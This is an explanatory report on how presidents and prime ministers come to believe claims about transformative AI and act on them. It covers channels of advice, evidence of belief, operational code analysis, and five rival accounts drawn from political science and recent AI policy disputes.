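# How heads of state form beliefs about transformative AI and act on them

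## Leaders, transformative AI and how outsiders can tell what a leader believes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Since the early 2020s, the heads of the largest AI companies and many researchers have told governments that the technology will soon remake economies and armies. Other researchers have told them that this is exaggerated. Presidents and prime ministers, few of whom have any technical training, have to decide whom to believe. Understanding how they decide takes history and political psychology as much as computer science, and it is difficult because outsiders cannot observe a leader's beliefs directly.

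In this report, a leader is the person who holds final executive authority in a state, whatever their title. In the United States that is the president. In the United Kingdom it is the prime minister, although the king is formally head of state. In China it is Xi Jinping, whose authority comes mainly from leading the Communist Party and much less from the state presidency.

A leader's beliefs about AI can matter because of the powers of the office. Leaders can propose budgets that put public money into computing centres or safety research, though a legislature usually has to agree. Many can invoke emergency or wartime laws. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used a defence-production law from the Korean War to make companies report to the government when they trained the largest AI models. Leaders can also restrict exports, as the United States has done since 2022 with advanced AI chips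 bound for China, and convene other leaders, as the British prime minister Rishi Sunak did for a summit on AI safety in November 2023. None of these leaders acted alone, and officials drafted most of the text. But a leader who becomes convinced that AI will transform the world can start giving instructions, whereas an official would first have to persuade the leader.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

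The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives three more detailed ways for an AI system to qualify. The system could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or accounted for more than half of the world's wages. Or it could be a surveillance system or weapon advanced enough to drive the transition itself. Here the term means AI that changes economies, armies and societies about as much as the industrial revolution did.

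Politicians like to speak of a "fourth industrial revolution", but using the phrase doesn't show that a leader accepts the claim above. Open Philanthropy has cautioned that people who use such phrases may legitimately mean something other than a change on the scale that claim describes.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, but researchers still disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes giving machines the kinds of tests that psychologists give people and combining the results into a score from 0 to 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, notes that this one doesn't settle whether a machine qualifies if it performs only when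 prompted. The standard also requires a machine to match people across the whole range of abilities, so a machine can know far more than people and still fail because of poor long-term memory, as the systems tested in 2025 did. Two leaders could therefore agree on everything they saw in a demonstration and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that can read scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, but can't do much else. Such a system would still speed up science enormously.

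Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Karnofsky uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires that it greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The word can now also mean AI in general, because President Donald Trump ordered US agencies in September 2026 to call all AI "super intelligence", about a week after he tried out the name in a speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

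### How claims reach a leader

A channel is a route by which a claim reaches a leader. For claims about AI there are seven worth separating:

- Advisers: the ministers and staff whom the leader sees most days, some of whom also control which other people and papers get through.
- Intelligence services, which report in secret on what rival states and foreign companies are building.
- Scientific bodies, from national academies to state testing centres such as the UK's AI Security Institute.
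- Executives of AI and chip companies. They know most about systems that are not yet on sale, and they have a great deal to gain from a government's favour.
- Other leaders, at summits and on the telephone.
- Media and fiction: after watching the film *WarGames* in 1983, Ronald Reagan asked his top general whether hackers could really break into military computers.
- The leader's own use of AI. Ulf Kristersson said in 2025, as Sweden's prime minister, that he often turned to ChatGPT for a second opinion.

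These channels overlap. An adviser may be repeating what an executive told her over dinner, and a newspaper story may have come from an intelligence official. Anyone who traces a leader's belief to the last person the leader spoke to can easily credit the wrong source.

### Saying, believing and doing

What a leader says, what the leader believes and what the leader does are separate facts, and any two of them can come apart.

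Saddam Hussein's case shows that what a leader says in public can differ from what he believes. He recorded thousands of his meetings and telephone calls, and American forces captured the recordings after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He spoke about the world with certainty in his speeches but qualified his views more when talking with his officials. He also described the United States to them as somewhat less hostile than he did in public.

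Lyndon Johnson acted against his own belief about Vietnam. In May 1964 he told his national security adviser, on a phone call he was recording, that he did not think Vietnam was worth fighting for, but the next year he sent combat troops there.

A government's public words can differ from its actions. In 1954, Dwight Eisenhower's government worked covertly to oust Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz. Officials publicly kept their distance from the plotters while the coup was under way, because they feared an international backlash and counted the operation a success only if they could plausibly deny it (Joseph and Malis, 2025).

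A prime minister who calls AI the biggest change since electricity may be trying to attract investors, and one who has never said "AGI" in public may be very frightened of it. A large AI budget is also weak evidence of what a leader believes when the money creates jobs in a marginal constituency.

### What counts as evidence of belief

Historians and analysts use five main kinds of evidence about what a leader believes. From least to most informative, they are speeches, leaks, memoirs, minutes and actions that require the leader to give something up. The order is rough, and a long run of speeches can reveal more than a single unreliable leak.

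A speech shows what a leader said but is weak evidence of anything else, because the leader chose or approved the words for their effect on an audience. Speeches still have some value as evidence, since outright lies between governments seem to be fairly rare. John Mearsheimer, a theorist of international relations, began *Why Leaders Lie* expecting to find statesmen lying to each other all the time, but had to work hard to find cases. When a speech misleads listeners, it is usually through emphasis or omission.

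Leaks let outsiders see into private meetings, but someone with an interest chooses what they see. Pew Research Center's *The Clinton Crisis and the Press* gives an example from the scandal over Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. A literary agent with a history of antipathy towards Clinton admitted that she had probably leaked the story of Lewinsky's blue dress, because she had to do something to get the media's attention. Pew found that the press often gave readers little hint of such motives. The story of the dress turned out to be true, but leakers can bias a true account by choosing what to release and when, and they do this more than they invent things. An aide who wants strict rules on AI will leak the meeting at which the president looked alarmed, while a colleague who wants no rules will leak a different one.

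Memoirs have a named author, whom other people who were present can contradict. But the author knows how events turned out and wants to look good. Interviews recorded for historians also take place long after the events. Miller Center's *Interview with David Kusnet* (2014), with one of Clinton's former speechwriters, took place in March 2010, nine years after Clinton left office. The temptation to improve the story will be strong with AI, since anyone who writes in 2035 about what a president believed in 2026 will know whether the forecasts came true.

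Declassified minutes and tapes are better, because they were made at the time and the speakers did not expect them to become public. They also show the speakers' reasons better than any other source. But note-takers choose what to leave out, officials who know that notes are being taken may talk for the record, and a leader may perform for the cabinet much as he does for a crowd. Tapes, the best of this material, are also becoming scarce, because few Western leaders have chosen to record themselves since Richard Nixon's tapes helped to end his presidency in 1974.

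Acts that require a sacrifice rank highest as evidence because an insincere leader has a reason to avoid them. A government that cuts its own forces becomes less able to fight, which is not true of one that only gives a speech about peace. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo gives such cuts as an example of behaviour that carries credible information about intentions. Governments seem to weigh evidence this way in practice. Min and Azusa Katagiri analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union pressed the Western powers to leave the city. They found that material actions shaped the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than Soviet statements did, and that private messages were a more precise guide than public ones. The study measures what persuaded the White House, not whether its view was accurate.

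A leader's actions don't reveal his reasons for them. A leader who bans the export of AI chips has shown that he will accept lost sales and angry chipmakers. He may have done it because he expects transformative AI within five years, because he wants to keep a rival's army from improving its present-day weapons, or because an election is coming. An outsider needs the minutes of the meetings where the ban was decided to tell which reason was his.

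Living leaders are harder to read than dead ones, mainly because the minutes of their meetings are released late. The Clinton Presidential Library processed a collection of speechwriting files in 2011, a decade after Clinton left office, and withheld some of the material for later release. For a leader still in power, outsiders have to rely on speeches, leaks and actions, and even leaks are scarce in Beijing. Serving leaders also have reason to keep others unsure of their beliefs while they negotiate, and aides who know those beliefs have reason to keep quiet because they want to keep their jobs.

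### Operational code analysis

Speeches are the most plentiful evidence outsiders have of a leader's beliefs, so political scientists have tried to learn more from them. Their best-known method is operational code analysis, which infers how a leader sees the political world by scoring the verbs the leader uses. Nathan Leites began this line of work after the Second World War, when the US government wanted help understanding how the Bolsheviks negotiated. Alexander George later reduced it to ten questions, five about the nature of politics (such as whether it is harmony or conflict, and how much anyone can control) and five about the best way to act. Scholars had to use their own judgment to answer these questions and could disagree, so a group led by Stephen Walker replaced judgment with counting. *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker,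 Schafer and Young, 1999) applied this method to the public speeches of George H. W. Bush and Clinton.

Dyson and Parent (2018), in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, set out the steps. The coder, nowadays a computer program, picks out each transitive verb (a verb with an object) and notes whether the one who acts is "self", meaning the leader or the leader's state, or "other". The verb then gets a value. Deeds count for more than words:

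| Kind of verb | Cooperative | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | appeal or support, +1 | oppose or resist, −1 |
| Commitment | promise a benefit, +2 | threaten a cost, −2 |
| Deed | reward, +3 | punish, −3 |

Vladimir Putin told interviewers, "We are using force against the bandits." The program would record the actor as self and the action as a punishment, scored −3. The sentence bears on how Putin thinks he should act, but it doesn't affect the score for how he sees other people because nobody else in it does anything.

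The score for how a leader sees others is an index called P-1, the perceived friendliness of the political world. It uses only the verbs attributed to others, and only their direction:

P-1 = share of positive verbs − share of negative verbs

P-1 runs from −1 (everyone else is hostile) to +1 (everyone else is friendly). Suppose a president gives a short speech on AI containing twenty verbs that describe what others do, such as allies supporting a treaty, a neighbour promising investment or a rival threatening to cut off the supply of chips. If thirteen of the verbs are positive and seven negative, the shares are 0.65 and 0.35, and P-1 is 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30.

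A score like that means little without others to compare it with. Dyson and Parent collected just over a million words that Putin spoke on foreign policy between his first day as acting president and the end of 2016. His P-1 was 0.48, the same as the average of eleven mainstream leaders of the period, while five leaders of "rogue" states averaged 0.15. His score varied by subject, and he was far more hostile on terrorism than on anything else. Towards the United States, the European Union and NATO, the Western military alliance, his average fell from 0.54 before 2014 to 0.22 from 2014 to 2016. When Dyson and Parent dated the change more closely, they found that it came after Russia's 2014 intervention in Ukraine, and they concluded that his complaints about NATO's expansion were a justification found afterwards. That is a strong conclusion to draw from public speech, because a leader can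 brood on something for years without mentioning it. Dyson and Parent concede that private records, if they were ever obtained, might change their results.

Saddam's private recordings also show the hostility that the method finds in his speeches, which is somewhat reassuring. But he is one dictator, and the method has another weakness in democracies, where somebody else usually writes the speech. David Kusnet, the former Clinton speechwriter, told a student audience that the job was trying to "draft speeches that presidents would have written themselves", according to Noronha, in *Former Speech Writer Compares Clinton, Bush Oratory Styles*. A good speechwriter may catch the president's beliefs but still chooses the verbs. If a cautious drafter turned two of the seven hostile verbs in the invented speech above into friendly ones (the rival now "appeals for" a deal on chips), the count would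 change to fifteen friendly and five hostile, and P-1 would rise from +0.30 to +0.50. The president's score would move from halfway towards the rogues to the middle of the mainstream, even though his beliefs hadn't changed. Two changed verbs would make little difference in a million words of speeches, but a drafting office that softened one verb in ten for years would still skew the score.

The obvious remedy is to score leaders' spontaneous remarks. Schafer and Crichlow (2000), in *Bill Clinton's operational code*, compared Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous remarks and judged the remarks better material, particularly for detecting personal leanings. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) also reports significant differences between Trump's written messages and his language in interviews, press conferences and tweets. Dyson and Parent pooled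 Putin's prepared speeches with his answers to questions, so his score presumably reflects his staff's writing in part.

Even with spontaneous speech, the program counts a friendly verb as friendly whether or not the speaker means it, and Luengas (2020) questioned whether the automated method is accurate for every type of politician. P-1 also has a limit that matters more for AI than for most subjects, because it measures how a leader sees other political actors. It could help to show that a president regards China as hostile, and so why he might fear a Chinese lead in AI, but it cannot show whether he expects AGI in three years or thinks the idea is a sales pitch.

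## Five accounts of what shapes a leader's beliefs and decisions

A leader's speeches reveal little about whether he expects transformative AI, so outsiders also need some idea of what usually influences leaders. Officials, scholars and campaigners have proposed five answers: evidence, trusted advisers, the companies that build the technology, the leader's earlier convictions, and the incentives of the job. Most people who favour one of these accept that the others sometimes apply. But the differences matter to anyone who wants a president to take AI more seriously, or less. That person should arrange a good demonstration if evidence influences leaders most, or get to know the chief of staff if advisers do, but the effort may be wasted if incentives decide everything.

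### The evidence account

According to the evidence account, leaders disregard a technology while its effects are only forecasts and take it seriously once the effects are visible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the boldest version of this account in *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024).

Aschenbrenner draws an analogy to the start of the Covid pandemic. In late February 2020 infections were growing exponentially, yet almost nobody around him took them seriously, and the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of national output. Aschenbrenner argues that people could not foresee where the growth would lead, but reacted with enormous force once the threat was close.

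Aschenbrenner expects AI to go the same way. Technology companies' revenues and share prices climb until they are impossible to ignore. AI systems start to automate software engineering and other office work. Leading scientists and executives come to agree that AGI is near, and then officials do too. At some point a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system helping a novice to make a biological weapon, makes AI's military importance obvious. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre, and by 2027 or 2028 the US government has some form of AGI project, perhaps run through contracts like those it has with Boeing. Aschenbrenner thinks this would be better than leaving superintelligence to startups, but he mainly claims that it will happen whether or not people want it to.

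Aschenbrenner admits that his story is much abbreviated, that a lot depends on which warnings come and when, and that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as he says it was even with the atomic bomb. The last concession is a large one, because if governments always respond late, anyone can explain inaction as lateness, and no amount of it would count against the account. But his dates make his version testable. If 2028 ends with AI still advancing quickly and no government project in sight, he was wrong about how leaders respond.

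Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, gave a more modest account in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He said he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear" in the White House, where he had no product to sell. He expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, probably while Trump was president, though he disliked the term AGI and doubted that the systems would do almost every cognitive task that soon. His team had been following the Chinese company DeepSeek since about November 2023, more than a year before its R1 model alarmed American investors. This fits the evidence account well, since people who had been watching the evidence were less surprised than others.

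Buchanan also explained why governments may be slow to see what is happening in AI. The Defense Department paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space, microprocessors and satellite navigation, so it understood them from the start and could steer them. Private companies paid for modern AI, and officials have had to learn about it from outside.

Buchanan found it harder to explain why so little policy followed from the belief. When Klein pressed him on jobs, he said that the White House had talked to economists, but that any serious response needed Congress, which was not going to act, and that the disruption would come after Biden's term. He said it had been more of an intellectual exercise. In his defense, he argued that someone can see a technology coming "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, a passage that readers of the forum LessWrong later picked out for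 discussion in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. The newsletter Understanding AI made much the same point more bluntly in the headline of its piece on the interview, *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*.

A person can believe a forecast and still have no idea what to do about it, so one LessWrong commenter seems too quick to conclude that officials could not really have grasped the danger because they did not nationalise or ban the work at once. Another commenter made the better objection that a government is too large and diffuse to "know" anything so complicated. Buchanan's testimony is good evidence of what one well-placed adviser believed, but weaker evidence about Biden. Buchanan said that Biden told his staff, in public and in private, that they had to move faster than governments normally do, but did not describe how Biden came to that view.

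Campaigners who think superintelligence could kill everyone often hold the evidence account too. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from If Anyone Builds It, names a lack of understanding as the main obstacle and lists warnings by American politicians as a sign that understanding is spreading. Some of these warnings may be weak evidence of that. One politician refused to vote for "skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, while arguing against a ten-year ban on state-level AI laws. A firm believer in states' rights could have said this without learning anything about AI.

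### The case for disbelief

The evidence account assumes that there is a real development for leaders to recognize. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, denies this in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human ability in every area, and he puts the chance of it in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He thinks a leader would be right to ignore the excitement.

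Lindsay's main reason is that machines have no stake in anything. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay applies this to military command, which officers often describe as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors now do much of the observing, automated weapons can do much of the acting, and AI can fill in missing data. But somebody still has to judge what is worth fighting for and what losses to accept, and Lindsay argues that this is as much a human job as it was in the Bronze Age.

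Lindsay also accuses AGI's prophets of contradicting themselves. In their book on AI, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and his co-authors wrote that AI would be a key determinant of world order, but also that it was an indiscriminately destabilising force. They imagined leaders who could not trust their best intelligence, but also machines that kill with very little uncertainty. Because anything follows logically from a contradiction, Lindsay concludes that a story built on contradictions can justify any policy.

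That charge is the weakest part of Lindsay's case. A forecaster can describe two incompatible futures without contradicting himself, and one of the passages Lindsay quotes from the book explicitly presents them as alternatives. His argument about judgment is stronger, but it addresses a very demanding idea of AGI, and AI could be transformative without meeting it. Lindsay also does not think that leaders who share his doubts about AGI can relax about AI. He worries about wars begun in the false hope that AI will win them, officers who can no longer think without it, and a financial crash when investors lose faith in it.

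The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes a position between Lindsay's and Klein's. He complained that Klein had announced the arrival of AGI with too much certainty, but agreed in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that it will matter a great deal when it comes.

### The adviser account

Few presidents could decide between Buchanan and Lindsay on the technical merits. According to the adviser account, they don't try to, and instead believe the people they trust. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders gives the most detailed explanation of how this can go wrong. She treats the leader as a principal and the advisers as agents, who act on his behalf, know more than he does, and may want something different. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), she argues that a leader's own experience of a subject affects the advice he gets in three ways.

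A leader's experience affects how well he can check his advisers' work. An experienced leader notices what a plan leaves out, and advisers who expect awkward questions criticise their own plans before he sees them. An inexperienced leader can have a plan explained to him in detail and still be unable to tell whether his advisers are any good.

A leader's experience also affects how much power advisers feel they have. Saunders uses an idea from the political scientist Steven Callander, who calls expertise invertible when a single missing fact, which might be the size of an enemy's arsenal, would turn a novice into an expert. Most policy is more complicated, so no briefing can make the novice the expert's equal. Advisers who realise this know that the decision is effectively theirs. They can become overconfident, and they tend to gather information only about the options they already favour.

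Finally, experience affects whether the leader hears disagreement. A president the public sees as inexperienced has a lot to lose if a famous adviser contradicts him, so he is tempted to shut that adviser out. Saunders suggests such a president may also like proposals that sound certain, and his staff soon learn to supply them.

She tests this on the two American wars against Iraq, which had many of the same advisers but different presidents. George H. W. Bush, who fought the war of 1991, had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president. His son George W. Bush, who invaded in 2003, had almost no experience of foreign policy. In 1990 Dick Cheney, the father's defence secretary, asked question after question about the attack plan because he felt obliged to show the president exactly what it would take and what could go wrong. Shortly before the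 2003 invasion, General Tommy Franks told the younger Bush that "lord mayors" would run Iraq's main towns after the war, and Bush, apparently satisfied, asked little more. Cheney was by then vice president and ran what the elder Bush later called "his own empire", for which the elder Bush blamed his son rather than Cheney.

Saunders admits that the comparison is imperfect. Between the wars, the attacks of September 11, 2001 took place and Iraq deteriorated, and the first war influenced the second. It is also hard to separate the effects of the younger Bush's inexperience from those of the hawkish views he and his advisers shared. Experience also has drawbacks, including overconfidence and opinions that are hard to change.

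In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) assembled records of 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They argue that advisers' own leanings for or against using force shape what the state does, even though the president has the final word.

If Saunders is right, AI should be an especially bad case, because expertise in one subject is of little help in another. In a classic experiment, chess masters struggled to make sense of randomly placed pieces. A president with thirty years in foreign policy is likely to be a beginner in machine learning. He can hire veterans to advise him on war and diplomacy, but AI policy has few, and many of the people who understand the technology best have worked for AI companies or invested in them.

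Advisers also affect what a leader can do once he has made up his mind. *The Insiders' Game* (2024), a later book by Saunders that she presented at Brookings, examines this influence. Voters can punish a president only every two or four years, but senior officials, generals and legislators can do it at any time, so he bargains with them. When Barack Obama announced in December 2009 that he was sending more troops to Afghanistan, his whole national security team sat in the front row, although its members had disagreed widely. Obama had first made them all read the plan and endorse it.

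Ronald Reagan managed this less well in Lebanon. *Shaping National Security Decisions* (Karlin, 2026), a former Pentagon official's review of the book, recounts that after a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983, Reagan ordered looser rules on the use of force, and his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, apparently did not carry out the order. A president who became convinced that AI was dangerous could meet the same resistance, though it may be weaker now. Saunders has since co-written an article whose title claims that the Supreme Court has removed the last remaining checks on executive power, according to an announcement by SIWPS, Columbia University's institute for the study of war and peace.

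Karlin thinks the book doesn't answer the important question of where these powerful insiders get their own information. They might get it from visits to war zones, think-tank reports or experts they invite to a round table. For AI the gap is serious, because when an adviser passes on what a company told her, the adviser account explains only how the claim got from her to the leader.

### The industry account

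On the industry account, AI companies shape leaders' decisions through their knowledge of the technology. Officials who want to understand a new system have to ask the company that built it, and the company chooses what to show them and which problems to discuss. By the time a decision reaches the leader, the only options left may be ones the industry accepts. This can happen without bribery or lying. The result is usually called regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they are supposed to govern.

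Kevin Wei and three colleagues made the most careful attempt to describe how industry influence works in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about the channels companies use. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means affecting which questions officials work on. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the companies' control of information. Seven named the status that comes with being close to the industry, and seven the capture of the media. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. These are informed opinions about how influence works and don't measure how much any leader's views have changed. Wei and his colleagues also accept that industry has a proper place in making policy, so access alone doesn't prove capture.

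*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, accuses David Sacks, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI and cryptocurrency, of steering Trump's AI policy to the industry's benefit. The group exists to scrutinise appointments like his, so it was likely to be critical.

Sacks also believes regulatory capture is happening, but he thinks a different company is doing it. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people should be optimistic about AI and also appropriately afraid of it. Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. The charge relies on an old argument in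 economics that strict rules protect large companies from competition, because large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams and small ones can't. A large company would therefore benefit if frightening stories led to strict rules.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later in a public statement. He said startups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He wrote that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard and had supported SB 53, a California safety law, only because Congress had not produced one. The heaviest duties in that law fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He also listed the points on which Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration.

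The revenue threshold is the strongest part of the reply, since a law that exempts small companies is a poor way to harm them. It doesn't fully answer the charge, because a company can gain from rules that its larger rivals dislike, and startups may suffer if every state writes a different law. But a financial motive alone doesn't prove Sacks's charge or show whether AI is dangerous. Anthropic could believe its warnings and still profit from them, just as Sacks could sincerely favour light regulation and still profit from it as an investor.

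The quarrel began before Trump returned to office. The investor Marc Andreessen said that in May 2024 senior Biden officials told him that two or three large companies would control AI under close government supervision, and that there would be no startups. Buchanan, who met Andreessen once, disputed this on The Ezra Klein Show, citing the administration's efforts to promote competition, although he thought the cost of the best models favoured big companies. Lindsay, who sympathises with neither camp, agrees that safety rules would benefit big companies by hindering startups, and adds that defence contractors similarly benefit from talk of a Chinese victory.

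Buchanan flatly denied that the companies had captured Biden's White House. The administration's only binding demand was that the leading laboratories share the results of their safety tests. He said the laboratories did not know the demand was coming, and not all of them were pleased. They seldom lobbied him for particular policies, and mostly told him to get ready because powerful AI was coming sooner than he thought. Critics of the industry could fairly reply that this is how companies set the agenda, since a company that persuades the White House that its product will change the world hardly needs to ask for anything else. The laboratories did mention that they would need a great deal of electricity, and in his last days in office Biden signed an order to speed up power supplies and permits for data centres.

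Still, companies in the industry don't always want the same thing. AI laboratories wanted restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, but Nvidia, which makes the chips, did not, and the White House sided against Nvidia. The account is most convincing when the companies agree. When they disagree, something else has to decide the outcome. Another problem, which the account's supporters find hard to answer, is that a leader who has been captured by the industry may well say the same things as one who has listened to the people who know most.

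### The conviction account

Leaders may have largely made up their minds before any of these people arrived. In the classic statement of this view, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that statesmen fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. News is usually ambiguous, so a leader reads it in the way that suits his beliefs, and then takes that reading as further support for them. It takes a lot of strong contrary evidence to change them.

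Saunders cites Jervis for the view that interpreting news in the light of earlier beliefs is part of rational analysis, because someone with no beliefs could not make sense of the news. Jervis also warned against praising leaders for open-mindedness merely because events proved them right. Some people who recognized the threat from Hitler early had distrusted Germany for years and would probably have distrusted a harmless German leader too. The same caution applies to AI, since a president who foresaw AGI may have weighed the evidence well or may have expected it anyway because of an interest in science fiction.

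Jacques Hymans tested a version of the conviction account on decisions about nuclear weapons in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He scored leaders' speeches on whether they saw their nation as fundamentally opposed to an outside enemy and whether they thought it at least that enemy's equal. He calls leaders who held both views oppositional nationalists, and argues that their combination of fear and pride makes them want the bomb. John Gorton in Australia and Atal Bihari Vajpayee in India fit the type. Most leaders don't fit it, which would explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons when dozens could have built them.

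A leader's convictions may also come from early life. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected biographies of more than 2,400 leaders who held power between 1875 and 2004. They found that leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts. They acknowledge, however, that countries do not pick their leaders at random. A state that expects a war may choose a soldier as its leader, in which case the soldier's past did not cause the war.

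The conviction account also offers a rival reading of the Iraq war. According to Saunders, George W. Bush came to office disliking the idea of rebuilding other countries, and he appointed advisers who felt the same. His government therefore never seriously considered planning for a large invasion force and a long occupation. If leaders pick advisers who share their convictions, much of what looks like the advisers' influence is the leader's own. More experience would not necessarily have helped. Saunders (2016), in *Mitch McConnell thinks you don't need experience to be president*, warned that Hillary Clinton, an unusually experienced candidate, might find her well-developed views hard to change.

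Convictions about AI often take the form of a favourite comparison. Buchanan told Klein that he and his colleagues had often talked to Biden about the early railways, which killed many people until air brakes and better signals made them safer and passengers became willing to use them. This comparison implies that safety rules help a technology to spread. Klein replied with nuclear power, whose supporters believe that a few frightening accidents led to so much regulation that the industry never matured. Two leaders can read the same report on AI accidents and reach opposite conclusions about what to do if one has railways in mind and the other nuclear power.

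The account's weakness is that it can explain almost anything after the event. Every leader has many convictions, and a historian who knows what a leader decided can usually find one that fits. Hymans guards against this by measuring beliefs separately from decisions. He also showed in a later book that many states that wanted the bomb failed to build it, so even a strong conviction may not achieve its aim. Few leaders came to office with settled views on AGI, so the account has to rely on their older beliefs about China, regulation or technology in general, which may favor different decisions.

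### The incentive account

Unlike all the accounts so far, the incentive account holds that a leader's beliefs make very little difference to what happens. Rival states, markets and voters reward some choices and punish others, whoever is in office.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, set out the theory, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). When a new technology makes the states that adopt it richer or better armed, their neighbours must either copy them or fall behind, and a state that falls too far behind may lose its independence. Eventually every important state has the technology, including those whose leaders hated it. For example, Japan's rulers restricted firearms for some two centuries while no foreign power threatened them, but they were buying modern weapons soon after American warships arrived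 in 1853.

Dafoe limits the claim to intense competition and to patterns that appear over long periods and across many states. Over a few years in one country, there is much more room for choice. This makes the theory hard to apply to a particular leader, because a presidential term lasts only a few years. Even if AI spreads everywhere by 2050 regardless of what anyone thinks of it, one president's beliefs could still determine how safely it spreads before 2030.

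Competition between the United States and China looks intense. Klein told Buchanan that Americans argue about everything in AI except the need to reach AGI before China does. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that rivalry gives companies and countries a reason to cut corners on safety. Leaders can understand the danger and still cut corners because each fears that the other side will not slow down.

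Leaders have other incentives besides rivalry. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, on The Spillover's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, says that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims conflict. Conflicting incentives can't settle a decision by themselves. Restricting chip exports, for example, slows China down but costs Nvidia sales. Buchanan's colleagues thought the restrictions were worth the lost sales because they believed that AI would matter enormously to national security. Officials who expected much less from AI could have faced the same incentives and decided against restrictions.

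Elections may also influence leaders less than this account assumes. Saunders said at Brookings that Americans rarely vote on foreign policy, and that voters seldom reward democratic leaders for victories, as when Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush lost the elections that followed theirs. AI could matter more to voters if it destroys jobs. Klein thinks Trump became president largely because of how Washington handled the jobs lost to trade with China.

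The most basic objection is that a leader can respond only to the incentives he sees. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A leader who wrongly believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might attack to prevent it, responding to an incentive that existed only because of his belief.

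### What each account predicts

Saunders, Jervis, Hymans and Dafoe were not writing about heads of state and AI, so applying their reasoning to it takes some extrapolation. In their simplest forms, the five accounts lead to these predictions:

| Question | Evidence | Adviser | Industry | Conviction | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does evidence move leaders? | Yes, late and then fast | If a trusted adviser vouches for it | Yes, but companies select it | Seldom; they fit it into old beliefs | Only if it changes the costs of acting |
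| Does the messenger matter? | Less and less as evidence mounts | A great deal | Yes, inside knowledge gives authority | Leaders listen to people who agree with them | Only if the messenger can reward or punish |
| Do reports or direct experience count for more? | Direct experience, which is harder to dismiss | Reports that a trusted person explains | Demonstrations that companies stage | Experience from before taking office | Neither counts for much |
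| Does industry access change beliefs? | Yes, if it reveals real capabilities | Mainly through advisers | Yes, towards what companies want | No, access follows agreement | Hardly; leaders grant it because they need the firms |
| Does belief produce action? | Yes, after a delay | If advisers go along with it | When the action suits the companies | Yes, even against advice | No, leaders in the same position act alike |

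Some of these accounts are easier to tell apart than others. When several leaders see the same strong evidence, their views should move closer together if the evidence account is right and stay about as far apart if the conviction account is right. Changing who delivers a message while keeping its content constant can test the messenger's influence.

The evidence and adviser accounts differ on the effect of direct experience. Aschenbrenner thinks officials will be frightened once they feel what is happening, and a demonstration is the obvious way to make them feel it. Saunders's reasoning implies that a beginner who watches a machine write a program still can't tell whether the result is remarkable or routine, and will ask an adviser.

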